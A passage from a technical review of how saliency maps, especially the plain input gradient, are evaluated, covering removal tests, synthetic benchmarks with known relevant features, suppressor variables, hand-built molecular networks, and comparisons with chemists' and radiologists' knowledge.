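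Song and colleagues prove that a map can get a better score while losing all its information about the model. Their example has two pixels, each set to black or white by a coin toss, and the label is the colour of the first. Depending on the model, the map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher, with equal probability. Removing the higher-ranked pixel removes the label half of the time, so accuracy averages 75%. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, and the score improves. But the new map is the same for every model, so it can't explain any of them.

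They then tested whether something similar happens with real images by blurring the maps before removing any pixels. The blurring used neither the image nor the network, so by a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, it couldn't add information about the network to a map. They compared the blurred and original versions of nine kinds of map, including some baselines, on three datasets and at three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons in all. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and a similar filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. For ROAD the counts were 78 and 76, so disguising the removed pixels doesn't eliminate the bias.

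Some of the 81 differences were small, but the overall link with blurriness was strong. Song and colleagues measured how much neighbouring values in the maps differ, which is low for blurry maps. In a straight-line fit, this measure accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. They want researchers to report blurriness alongside ROAR scores and not to rank methods by ROAR alone, but they don't advise abandoning it.

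A higher score after blurring doesn't prove that the map got worse. The theorem limits how much information a map contains, not how well its ranking uses that information. If a speckled map's bright dots cluster on the right region, averaging neighbouring scores could improve the ranking. The result for the random block is harder to explain this way.

### Different measures, different winners

Removal tests often disagree with each other even without retraining. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used a small network trained on CIFAR-10 to score an edge detector and four attribution methods, including the plain gradient. They removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels first and replaced them with the average colour or random colours.

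When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the plain gradient tied with a form of relevance propagation if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, but beat it if they were replaced with random colours. One reason may be that an edge replaced by a uniform colour is still visible as an edge. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best, although it ignores the network.

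The ranking of methods also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with a statistic that is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. The method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image. They studied a single network, and they present their results as a warning that such measures can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

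*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found similar problems in medical imaging. It compared seven kinds of heatmap for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. The researchers either replaced patches with black, white or the scan's darkest value, or blocked the network's attention to them, which removes a patch without putting anything in its place.

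With black patches, every method's area under the deletion curve was between 0.346 and 0.358, and random removal scored 0.355, so the heatmaps looked almost worthless. With blocked attention, the best two methods scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for random removal. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches made the scans so unlike the training data that it hardly mattered which patches were removed. The ranking of the top methods also changed with the type of replacement.

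Poolpol and colleagues found a second pitfall in comparing maps made for one class with maps that are the same for every class. Grad-CAM explains a particular class, while some attention maps don't. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Part of its lead therefore came from its maps being class-specific. The study is evidence about the tests rather than about gradient maps, because the network was only 57% accurate and they did not test the plain input gradient.

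### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that better measurement often can't settle these disagreements, because the measures test different claims. They build a model with four features and an output of 20, and compare three explanations, here called A, B and C.

| | Top two features | Error in predicting single removals | Output lost when only the top two stay | Output lost when the top two go |
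|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each column is an established test of faithfulness, with the best score in bold. Explanation A predicts exactly how far the output falls when any one feature is removed. Keeping only B's top two features preserves the output best, and removing C's top two lowers it most. The best explanation differs by test because the model's features interact, not because of measurement error, so the result depends on which features change together.

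Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on how the explanation will be used. For instance, US lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice that has room for only two reasons omits both. But correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the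 applicant no reason to check it.

Their analysis covers tests of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains a new network on images with the highlighted pixels removed. The lesson still seems to apply, because ROAR tests yet another claim. It tests whether the highlighted pixels hold information about the label that the new network can't get from the remaining pixels.

### Reading a poor score for the plain gradient

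The plain gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input, but removing a feature is a large change. In the hand-worked network at (1, 0.5), the gradient correctly predicts the effect of lowering x₁ by 0.01, but it predicts that setting x₁ to zero will lower the output by 4, when the actual fall is 2.5. The first column of the table above uses the squared error of these predictions, which is 0 for the small change and 2.25 for the removal. The same map can therefore score perfectly or poorly on the same measure, depending on the size of the change.

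So a poor removal score doesn't show that the gradient mismeasures sensitivity. It also doesn't show that the original network ignores the bright pixels, since the retrained network may have found the same information next to them. Some of the plain gradient's disadvantage against smoother methods probably comes from its speckle, because removing speckled pixels leaves scattered holes. A ranking that is just as speckled but unrelated to the image, such as the map of a different photograph, would be a fairer control than random pixels.

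The DiffROAR results are harder to attribute to speckle, because the bottom-ranked pixels come from the same map as the top-ranked ones and speckle alone gives neither group an obvious advantage. The shapes of the two masks could still reveal different amounts about the label, but the simplest reading is that large gradients in those ResNets were a bad guide to where the information was. That is a reason for caution when using a plain gradient map of an ordinary image network to find the part of a scan that carries the diagnosis.

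The plain gradient did better in the earlier deletion test on language models, where blanking out its top tokens did several times as much harm as blanking out random ones. That test ran the original models on the damaged text without retraining them. Damage alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because random blanking removed the same number of tokens, although losing a rare name may make a sentence stranger than losing a comma.

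Shah and colleagues regard the lack of known correct answers as a key shortcoming of removing features and retraining. They built an artificial dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant pixels were.

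## Tests on data where the relevant features are known

Researchers who build their own images can put all the information about the label in a known place and check whether a saliency map highlights that place. They can't do this with ordinary photographs.

Haufe and colleagues point out that artificial data can't cover every realistic situation, so tests on it are mainly useful for exposing a method's failures. A method is definitely faulty if it fails on a simple picture of a digit, but it could pass that test and still fail on a chest X-ray, where the signs of disease can be faint, spread out and correlated with much else in the image.

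Knowing which features are informative also doesn't show which ones a trained model uses, since the model may need only one of two duplicate pixels. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, accounts for this with importance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total score that falls on relevant features. A map that puts its whole score on one relevant pixel gets 1, as does a map that spreads it over all of them.

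### A digit and an empty pattern

Shah and colleagues made each BlockMNIST image by stacking two 28-by-28-pixel squares. One square holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the "null block", holds a pattern of straight lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

A fully connected network and a ResNet-18 both reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. Blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. But their gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

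Shah and colleagues suspected what they call feature leakage, in which the map for one image also highlights places that matter only in other images. By this explanation, the map highlights the bottom block when the digit is on top because the digit is at the bottom in half of the dataset. To test this, they trained new networks on a version with the digit always on top. The maps then highlighted the digit and not the null block. These networks were only about 55% accurate when the digit moved to the bottom, which fits the explanation, since they had never learned to respond to digits there.

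Shah and colleagues also checked whether the stray highlights were left over from the network's initial random weights. This seems unlikely, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before and uncorrelated with them. The stray highlights also appeared with other pairs of digits, with all ten digits, and in maps from Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that covers patches of the image. Maps for robust networks highlighted only the digit.

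Shah and colleagues object that people usually want to know which part of *this* image led to the prediction, and that from the bright null block they would conclude that the network relied on the pattern of lines. The objection is strong, because the networks gave almost the same answers without the pattern. A defender of the gradient can still say that the bright block is correct, because drawing digit-like strokes there would change the output, and Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight.

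### The feature-leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can happen in a much simpler setting. An input consists of d blocks of numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains y times a fixed pattern of length 1. Every block, including this one, contains random noise of length at most η, which the theorem assumes is less than 1/(10d). With ten blocks, the noise in each block is less than a hundredth as long as the signal.

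The classifier is a network with one hidden layer of rectifiers, in the limit of infinite width. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. This is a classifier whose least confident correct answer is as confident as possible for weights of a fixed total size.

The theorem states that there is a max-margin classifier for which, at every input:

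- the gradient of the loss has the same nonzero length on every block in the first half;
- the gradient is exactly zero on every block in the second half.

The map therefore separates places that can carry the signal from places that never do, but it can't show which block carries the signal in a particular input.

Suppose there are ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Every input then has a single nonzero entry, which is +1 or −1 and lies somewhere in x₁ to x₅. Up to a constant factor, the classifier in the proof is

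f(x) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s), with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

If x₃ = 1 and the rest are zero, the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). (The second rectifier is at its kink here, but either choice of slope gives five equal scores.) Only x₃ is responsible for the output, yet x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₅ get the same score, because the classifier first adds the five numbers.

A different classifier keeps the five numbers apart:

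g(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], for i from 1 to 5.

It gives the same output as f for every input in the data, but its gradient at the same input is 3 for x₃ and zero for everything else. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier of this form.

If an adversary can move every entry by up to 0.35, the sum s can fall by 1.75, from 1 to −0.75, and f gives the wrong answer. The output of g falls only from 2 to 0.75, so its answer is still right. In experiments with networks 10,000 units wide, all of them 100% accurate, ordinary training spread the gradient equally over the five entries, while training against changes of 0.35 concentrated it on the one that carried the signal.

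Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output of f but not of g, so each gradient describes its own classifier correctly. However, only the gradient of g shows which entry determined the outcome.

The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer and data with almost no noise, and it shows only that a max-margin classifier with this property exists. In experiments on BlockMNIST, leakage also occurs in deeper networks. Shah and colleagues suggest leakage as a likely reason for the plain gradient's poor DiffROAR scores. This is plausible because the position of objects also varies in photographs, but they can't confirm it without knowing which pixels are relevant.

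### A feature that only cancels noise

The null block is useless to the classifier. Suppressor variables, like age in the blood-pressure example, are harder to judge because the classifier needs them even though they are unrelated to the label.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the simplest case:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = the same noise.

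The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so both features get the same score. But x₂ is only noise, and knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label.

A suppressor can outrank the informative feature. In a related example from Haufe and colleagues, the two features contain noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear classifier gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on x₁. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this weight is −1.01, so the suppressor narrowly ranks first. Its weight grows in magnitude as the noise in x₂ shrinks.

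Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if every feature it gives a nonzero score is statistically related to the label. The plain gradient lacks this property, as do Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and the common forms of SHAP. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores of many methods for a problem with two features. A few methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and these use the distribution of the data as well as the model.

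### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, applied this idea to images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appears as two blobs on the left, one at the top and one at the bottom. A distractor unrelated to the label appears as two blobs along the top, so the patterns overlap in the top-left corner. The top-right blob contains only the distractor, which makes it a suppressor.

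The plain gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the gradient's score on such data can be calculated from the weights of the best linear classifier. If the remaining noise is weak compared with the distractor, these weights are in the proportion 1 for the bottom-left blob, 0.5 for the top-left and −0.5 for the top-right. The two left blobs carry the signal, so the gradient's importance mass accuracy is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The other quarter of the total importance falls on the top-right blob, the suppressor, whose weight is as large in absolute value as the top-left blob's.

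*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to problems that a linear classifier can't solve. Its images contain T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris pieces on a noisy background. In one version, the shapes move and rotate. In another, both shapes appear in every image, and the label depends on whether their signs match. Some backgrounds consist of smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a network can use the pixels beside a shape to help subtract the noise from the shape.

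Popular explanation methods often did no better on these images than random scores or an edge detector. The edge detector did well partly because the shapes have sharp outlines. Gjølbye and colleagues found that edge detectors failed on examples from another benchmark, which adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, because the lesions lack clear edges. The ranking of methods on one artificial dataset is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

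Gjølbye and colleagues also give a three-feature example in which the plain gradient does surprisingly badly. There are two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and the label is positive if they have the same sign. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and the gradient of this product is

(s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −2, the scores are 2, 1 and 3, so the pure noise feature, x₃, ranks first. This happens for every input with a negative label, because the difference between two numbers of opposite sign is always larger in magnitude than either of them. When the signs agree, x₃ never ranks first. A user who looked only at negative cases would conclude that x₃ was the main feature.

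### Turning weights into patterns

The same paper proposes a correction called PatternLocal. It starts from a linear approximation of the model near the input, which can be the gradient itself, and then uses the data to find out which features vary together with the approximation's output:

1. Take the weights w of the linear approximation.
2. Compute ỹ = w · x for the training examples, and give more weight to examples close to the input.
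3. Score each feature by its covariance with ỹ, divided by the variance of ỹ.

In the two-feature example, the signal is ỹ = x₁ − x₂. It varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so over the whole dataset x₁ scores 1 and the suppressor, x₂, scores 0. Gjølbye and colleagues calculated that x₃ also scores zero in the three-feature example, and their simulation gave almost zero.

These calculations use the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to nearby examples changes them. Suppose the signal and the noise are both normally distributed with variance 1, and a Gaussian window of width 1 sets the weights. The scores are then about (0.67, −0.33), so the suppressor's score is still half the size of x₁'s. With a width of 3, the scores are about (0.91, −0.09). A very narrow window produces almost the original gradient. As with Parzen windows, the user has to choose between a local explanation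 and one that draws on enough of the data to be useful.

On the Tetris images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods, including the plain gradient, on most of the problems with moving shapes or sign combinations. The exception was moving shapes on smoothed noise, where edge detectors did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favors methods with many settings over the plain gradient, which has none, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method against the known answers, which aren't available for a real scan. PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input and line up with it, which are easier to get for brain scans than for everyday photographs.

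Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whitening, which transforms the data into new features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the two-feature example with equal variances, one common form of whitening gives new features with weights of 0.89 and −0.45. Both new features are related to the label, so neither weight is a false positive. But each new feature mixes x₁ and x₂, so a doctor who wanted a score for age would get one for a blend of age and blood pressure.

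### A watermark that the model may or may not use

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether saliency maps respond to what a network has learned or just to whatever stands out in the image. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. Networks trained on these photographs could use the watermark to help tell cats from dogs. The researchers trained other networks on photographs in which half of each class had the watermark, or on photographs with no watermark.

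The first group of networks used the watermark to separate cats from dogs. Its score on this task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 on photographs of the same kind to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The maps should therefore have given the watermark a much higher score for these networks than for the others.

How strongly the maps highlighted the watermark area depended much more on whether the test photograph had a watermark (more than 45% of the variation) than on whether the watermark had been a clue in training (at most 3%). The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without any watermarks.

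The study tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, but not the plain gradient. The watermark scored much lower when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, which suggests that multiplying by the pixel's value causes part of the effect. The figures may not apply to the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the pixel's value, but they show why a bright watermark on a map is weak evidence without a comparison. The earlier study of the logo on garbage trucks included a comparison with two other networks, whose maps highlighted the truck.

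### Which answer counts as correct

A benchmark that marks x₂ as irrelevant gives a lower score to a map that highlights x₂. Whether this is fair depends on the map's purpose, which researchers disagree about.

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should highlight only features related to the label, because the common uses of explanations assume it. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may reject a good model, and a scientist may mistake the score for a discovery. They also question whether a model like x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂ in any ordinary sense. If the noise shared by the two features rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same.

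The opposing view is that an explanation should accurately describe the model. The output of x₁ − x₂ falls by 1 if x₂ rises by 1 while x₁ stays the same, and the gradient correctly shows this. If the signal is +1 or −1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, a developer who dropped x₂ because an explanation gave it a score of zero would reduce the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 63%. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, and that most existing methods aim to provide one.

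The two sides consider different changes. The gradient with respect to x₂ measures how the output responds when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed. In data of this kind, x₂ can rise by 1 while x₁ stays fixed only if the noise rises by 1 and the signal falls by 1, so the output falls. Haufe and colleagues consider a change in the noise alone, which changes both features.

x₂ is unrelated to the label by itself, but it is informative once we know x₁. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes suppression as a form of collider bias, which arises when two unrelated causes affect the same thing. Here the signal and the noise both affect x₁, so if we know that x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 3, we can infer that the signal is 1.

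A method given only the model cannot both meet the first side's standard and report every informative feature the model uses. Suppose that in a second dataset, x₁ is the signal plus some noise, and x₂ is minus the signal plus separate noise of the same size. The best linear model is again x₁ − x₂, but now x₂ carries as much information about the label as x₁. A method given only the model has to produce the same map for both datasets, so it either highlights the suppressor in the first or misses an informative feature in the second.

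BlockMNIST is a more serious problem for the gradient than the benchmarks with suppressors, because the pattern of lines was unrelated to the label and the classifier did not need it for the prediction.

### Molecular networks with known workings

One way around the dispute is to design the model as well as the data. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks by choosing every weight by hand, with no training. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule, such as a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom.

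The networks treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. Each layer passes numbers between neighbouring atoms, so the numbers at each atom gradually come to reflect more of its surroundings. The weights let a signal through only if the atoms and bonds fit the motif. Matuszek and colleagues found no errors when they tested each network on molecules with the motif and on more than five million without it. A shortcut learned in training therefore can't explain a map that highlights the wrong atoms.

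They built each network with two different final steps. Let p be the product of an atom's final activations, which is positive only if the atom completes the motif. One version outputs the largest p in the molecule. The other computes

ReLU(1 − Π ReLU(1 − p)),

where the product Π runs over all atoms. Its output is always exactly 1 if the motif is present and 0 if it isn't. Both versions make the same decisions.

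Matuszek and colleagues scored each map by the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen other atom, counting ties as half. A perfect map scores 1 and a blank map scores 0.5. The table gives the average over the 14 motifs.

| Method | Largest value | Exactly 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

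The collapse in the second column is caused by the saturation problem described in the mathematical section. If p is 2 for some atom, then ReLU(1 − p) is zero, so the product is zero and the output is 1. A small change in p doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero for every atom. (If p is exactly 1, a decrease would lower the output, but software treats the slope of a rectifier at zero as zero.) Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because its path starts from an empty input and passes through the region where the output rises.

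With the largest-value version, the plain gradient has another failure: if a molecule contains the motif twice, only one copy receives any gradient, as happens with a max-pooling layer. The benchmark counts this as an error because it treats every copy as relevant. That definition of relevance is a choice, even though every weight is known, because removing either copy alone would leave the decision unchanged. The plain gradient ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for only one of the 14 motifs, and that motif had only 22 test molecules.

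Integrated Gradients also ranked at least one atom wrongly in about 15% of molecules for one motif. Some atoms outside a motif don't affect the final output but do affect the network's internal values partway along the path, so the method assigns them importance. Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt one of the networks with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbours. Its classifications stayed the same, but the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100% to 7.6%.

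They warn against using these scores to rank methods. Hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but the failure may be rare in trained networks.

The researchers also built a network with a more common type of layer to see how much the results depended on their unusual design. This network detects whether a molecule contains both a fluorine atom attached to another atom and a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen. The plain gradient had the best average score of the seven methods tested, at 0.788, compared with 0.708 for Integrated Gradients. But the plain gradient ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 9,999 molecules.

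The gradient repeatedly misses the atom next to the fluorine. The network's output depends on that atom being present, because it receives the fluorine's signal, but the atom's own features add nothing to the output. Only the plain gradient highlighted the oxygen atom, and it did so by accident. The input represents each atom as a list with a 1 for its own element and a 0 for every other element. The gradient for the oxygen entry is zero, so the atom's score comes from the entries for other elements and measures what would happen if the atom were partly another element.

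## Evidence from chemistry, medicine and studies with people

The hand-built molecular networks were designed to detect motifs that researchers had chosen. Chemists also know of real motifs that make a compound dangerous, so they can check the gradients of a classifier trained on laboratory results against these motifs. This check produced the most encouraging evidence for the plain gradient.

### Toxic substructures

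A new drug must not cause mutations in DNA, and the standard laboratory check for this is the Ames test. Baehrens and colleagues had Ames results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by 142 counts of how often particular arrangements of atoms occur in the molecule, and put these counts on a common scale. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The classifier scores a random mutagenic compound higher than a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

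This classifier outputs probabilities, so the researchers could differentiate it directly, without the Parzen-window surrogate. For each test compound, they computed the gradient of the probability that it is mutagenic and kept the signs. A positive entry means that slightly more of the corresponding substructure would make the classifier more confident that the compound causes mutations.

The 142 features included ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic and five they knew to be detoxifying, according to a published list. The gradients were positive for nine of the ten toxic substructures and negative for all five detoxifying ones.

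To test whether the gradients could have revealed these substructures without the list, Baehrens and colleagues averaged each feature's gradient over the test compounds and ranked all 142 features. Nine of the ten toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, came 81st. Few compounds in the data contain it, and too few of those were in the training set. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would average if they filled the last five places. In a random order, both groups would average about 71.5. Ten other random splits of the data confirmed the overall results.

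The gradients also recovered a known exception. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, tend to make molecules mutagenic, but not steroids, a family that includes many hormones. The epoxide gradient was just below zero for almost all the steroids with an epoxide and positive for almost all the other compounds with one. Another toxic substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have less effect in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this nitrosamine effect in the pharmaceutical literature and report no laboratory test of it, so it remains a hypothesis.

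### Why chemistry may have suited the gradient

Averaging over thousands of compounds removes most random error. Suppose a substructure's true effect is 1, and the gradient for each compound is off by about 10 in a random direction. A single gradient is almost useless, but the average of 4,512 independent gradients is off by only about 0.15. A radiologist looking at the heatmap of one scan has no such average to use.

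Averaging helps only if a feature means the same thing in every input. An epoxide group has the same meaning in any molecule, but the top-left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wing in another. The chemistry data also had only 142 features, all recognisable to a chemist, while a photograph has many thousands of pixels that mean little individually.

The smoothness of the classifier probably helped too. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a chemist has to add a whole epoxide, so the gradient is useful only if it roughly predicts the effect of that larger change. It can do this if the probability changes steadily over that distance. A Gaussian process with smooth bumps has none of the kinks that make a rectifier network's gradient jump.

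Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If the classifier used a harmless substructure as a suppressor, to cancel noise in another feature, its score would still be misleading no matter how many compounds were averaged. The result also depends on keeping the signs, because magnitudes alone couldn't have separated toxic substructures from detoxifying ones.

The study shows that the classifier and its gradients together agree with chemistry, which is slightly different from showing that the gradients are faithful. Baehrens and colleagues don't compare their ranking with a count of how often compounds with each substructure are mutagenic. Such a count might have found many of the same substructures without a classifier. The steroid result is more impressive because an overall count would hide it, although a chemist who suspected the exception could count the steroids separately.

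### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In medical imaging, researchers often check whether a heatmap covers the diseased area that an expert has marked. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applies this check to eight methods, including the plain gradient, on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has boxes around signs of pneumonia.

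For comparison, they included a network trained on the experts' markings to locate the disease, and an "average mask" made by averaging all the markings in the training and validation data. The average mask is the same for every patient and contains no information about the classifier.

The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the marked area scores higher than one outside it, so random scores would give 0.5. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients and scores regions instead of single pixels.

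| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average mask | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.874 | 0.947 |

The plain gradient did clearly better than guessing, but worse than using the same fixed picture for every image. Its maps matched the markings better for a trained network than for one with random weights, so they did contain some information about where the disease was.

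These scores make the maps look more useful than they are, because the marked areas are small. Suppose the trapped air fills 2% of an image, and the brightest 10% of the heatmap covers half of it. Nine out of ten of those bright pixels then lie outside the trapped air. Arun and colleagues therefore preferred the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when pixels are wrongly highlighted and is 1 for a perfect map. By this measure, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 on pneumothorax, compared with 0.142 for the average mask and 0.404 for the network trained on outlines. On pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.465 for the average mask and 0.596 for the network. Only XRAI beat the average mask on either collection. The plain gradient was significantly worse than the average mask on pneumothorax.

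Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier twice and compared the two sets of maps. On both collections, the gradient maps had a structural similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, gradient maps from two networks of different designs had a similarity of 0.169, the lowest of the eight methods. Two separately trained networks that locate pneumothorax directly had a similarity of 0.976. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two classifiers need not rely on the same evidence, so their maps could differ and still be faithful. But a hospital that updated its classifier might see a very different map for the same scan, even with the same diagnosis.

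Experts also disagree with one another about where a disease begins and ends on an image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) measured this disagreement. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and three others outlined the same findings independently. The second group's outlines served as a human benchmark for seven heatmap methods, which included Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM but not the plain gradient.

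They used two measures. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one of their examples, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, it was 26.6% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. For lung lesions its overlap was 76.2% worse, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung tissue, it was 56.1% better. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. One likely reason is that its grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell is about 140 pixels across on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide.

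Even the radiologists' outlines overlapped only moderately, with the highest average, 0.720, for enlarged hearts. A low overlap therefore partly reflects how hard the task is.

### Whose fault is a mismatch?

A map can miss the diseased area because the classifier relies on something else or because the map is wrong. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A classifier can learn to identify the disease from the tube, much of which lies outside the outlined area. A faithful map of this classifier would highlight the tube and score badly, even though it revealed a serious fault in the classifier.

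The classifier may instead respond to the disease itself while the map highlights the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues call this the "nightmare scenario", since a hospital could reject a good classifier because of a bad map. The classifier and the map can also both be wrong. All three cases give a poor score, so the hospital can't tell from the score which case it is in.

The classifier in Saporta and colleagues' study detected medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969. But the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The classifier may have used other signs that a patient had a device, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to find a thin tube.

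A saliency map can overlap poorly with a radiologist's outline even when both are reasonable. *MedicalPatchNet*, which describes a chest X-ray classifier designed to explain its own decisions, gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist naturally outlines the whole heart, but a classifier may need only the heart's edges to estimate its size.

A close match doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the classifier either, since the average mask matched the markings fairly well without using any classifier. Comparing maps with experts' markings is a better test of whether a map can help someone find the disease. For that purpose, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease, which did better than every heatmap method in their tests.

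### Planting a false clue

Researchers can get around this problem by training a classifier to rely on a clue they have planted, so that they know what a faithful map should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto pictures of the sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

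They compared its maps with an ideal map that highlights the whole background and nothing else. The structural similarity was 0.62 for the plain gradient and almost zero for random noise, so the plain gradient did highlight the false clue. They also tried a more lenient ideal map, which accounts for how strongly each method highlights different parts of a background when no animal is present. The plain gradient scored 0.83 against that map.

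SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in the remove-and-retrain test, scored 0.06 and 0.08 against the first ideal map but 0.89 and 0.98 against the second. Even when researchers know which region matters, they must still decide how a correct map should spread its scores within it.

The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared the maps of these images with maps from a network trained on the right labels. The two sets of maps looked similar for every method, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person checking them would have little chance of spotting the mislabelled images.

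### A clue that nobody suspects

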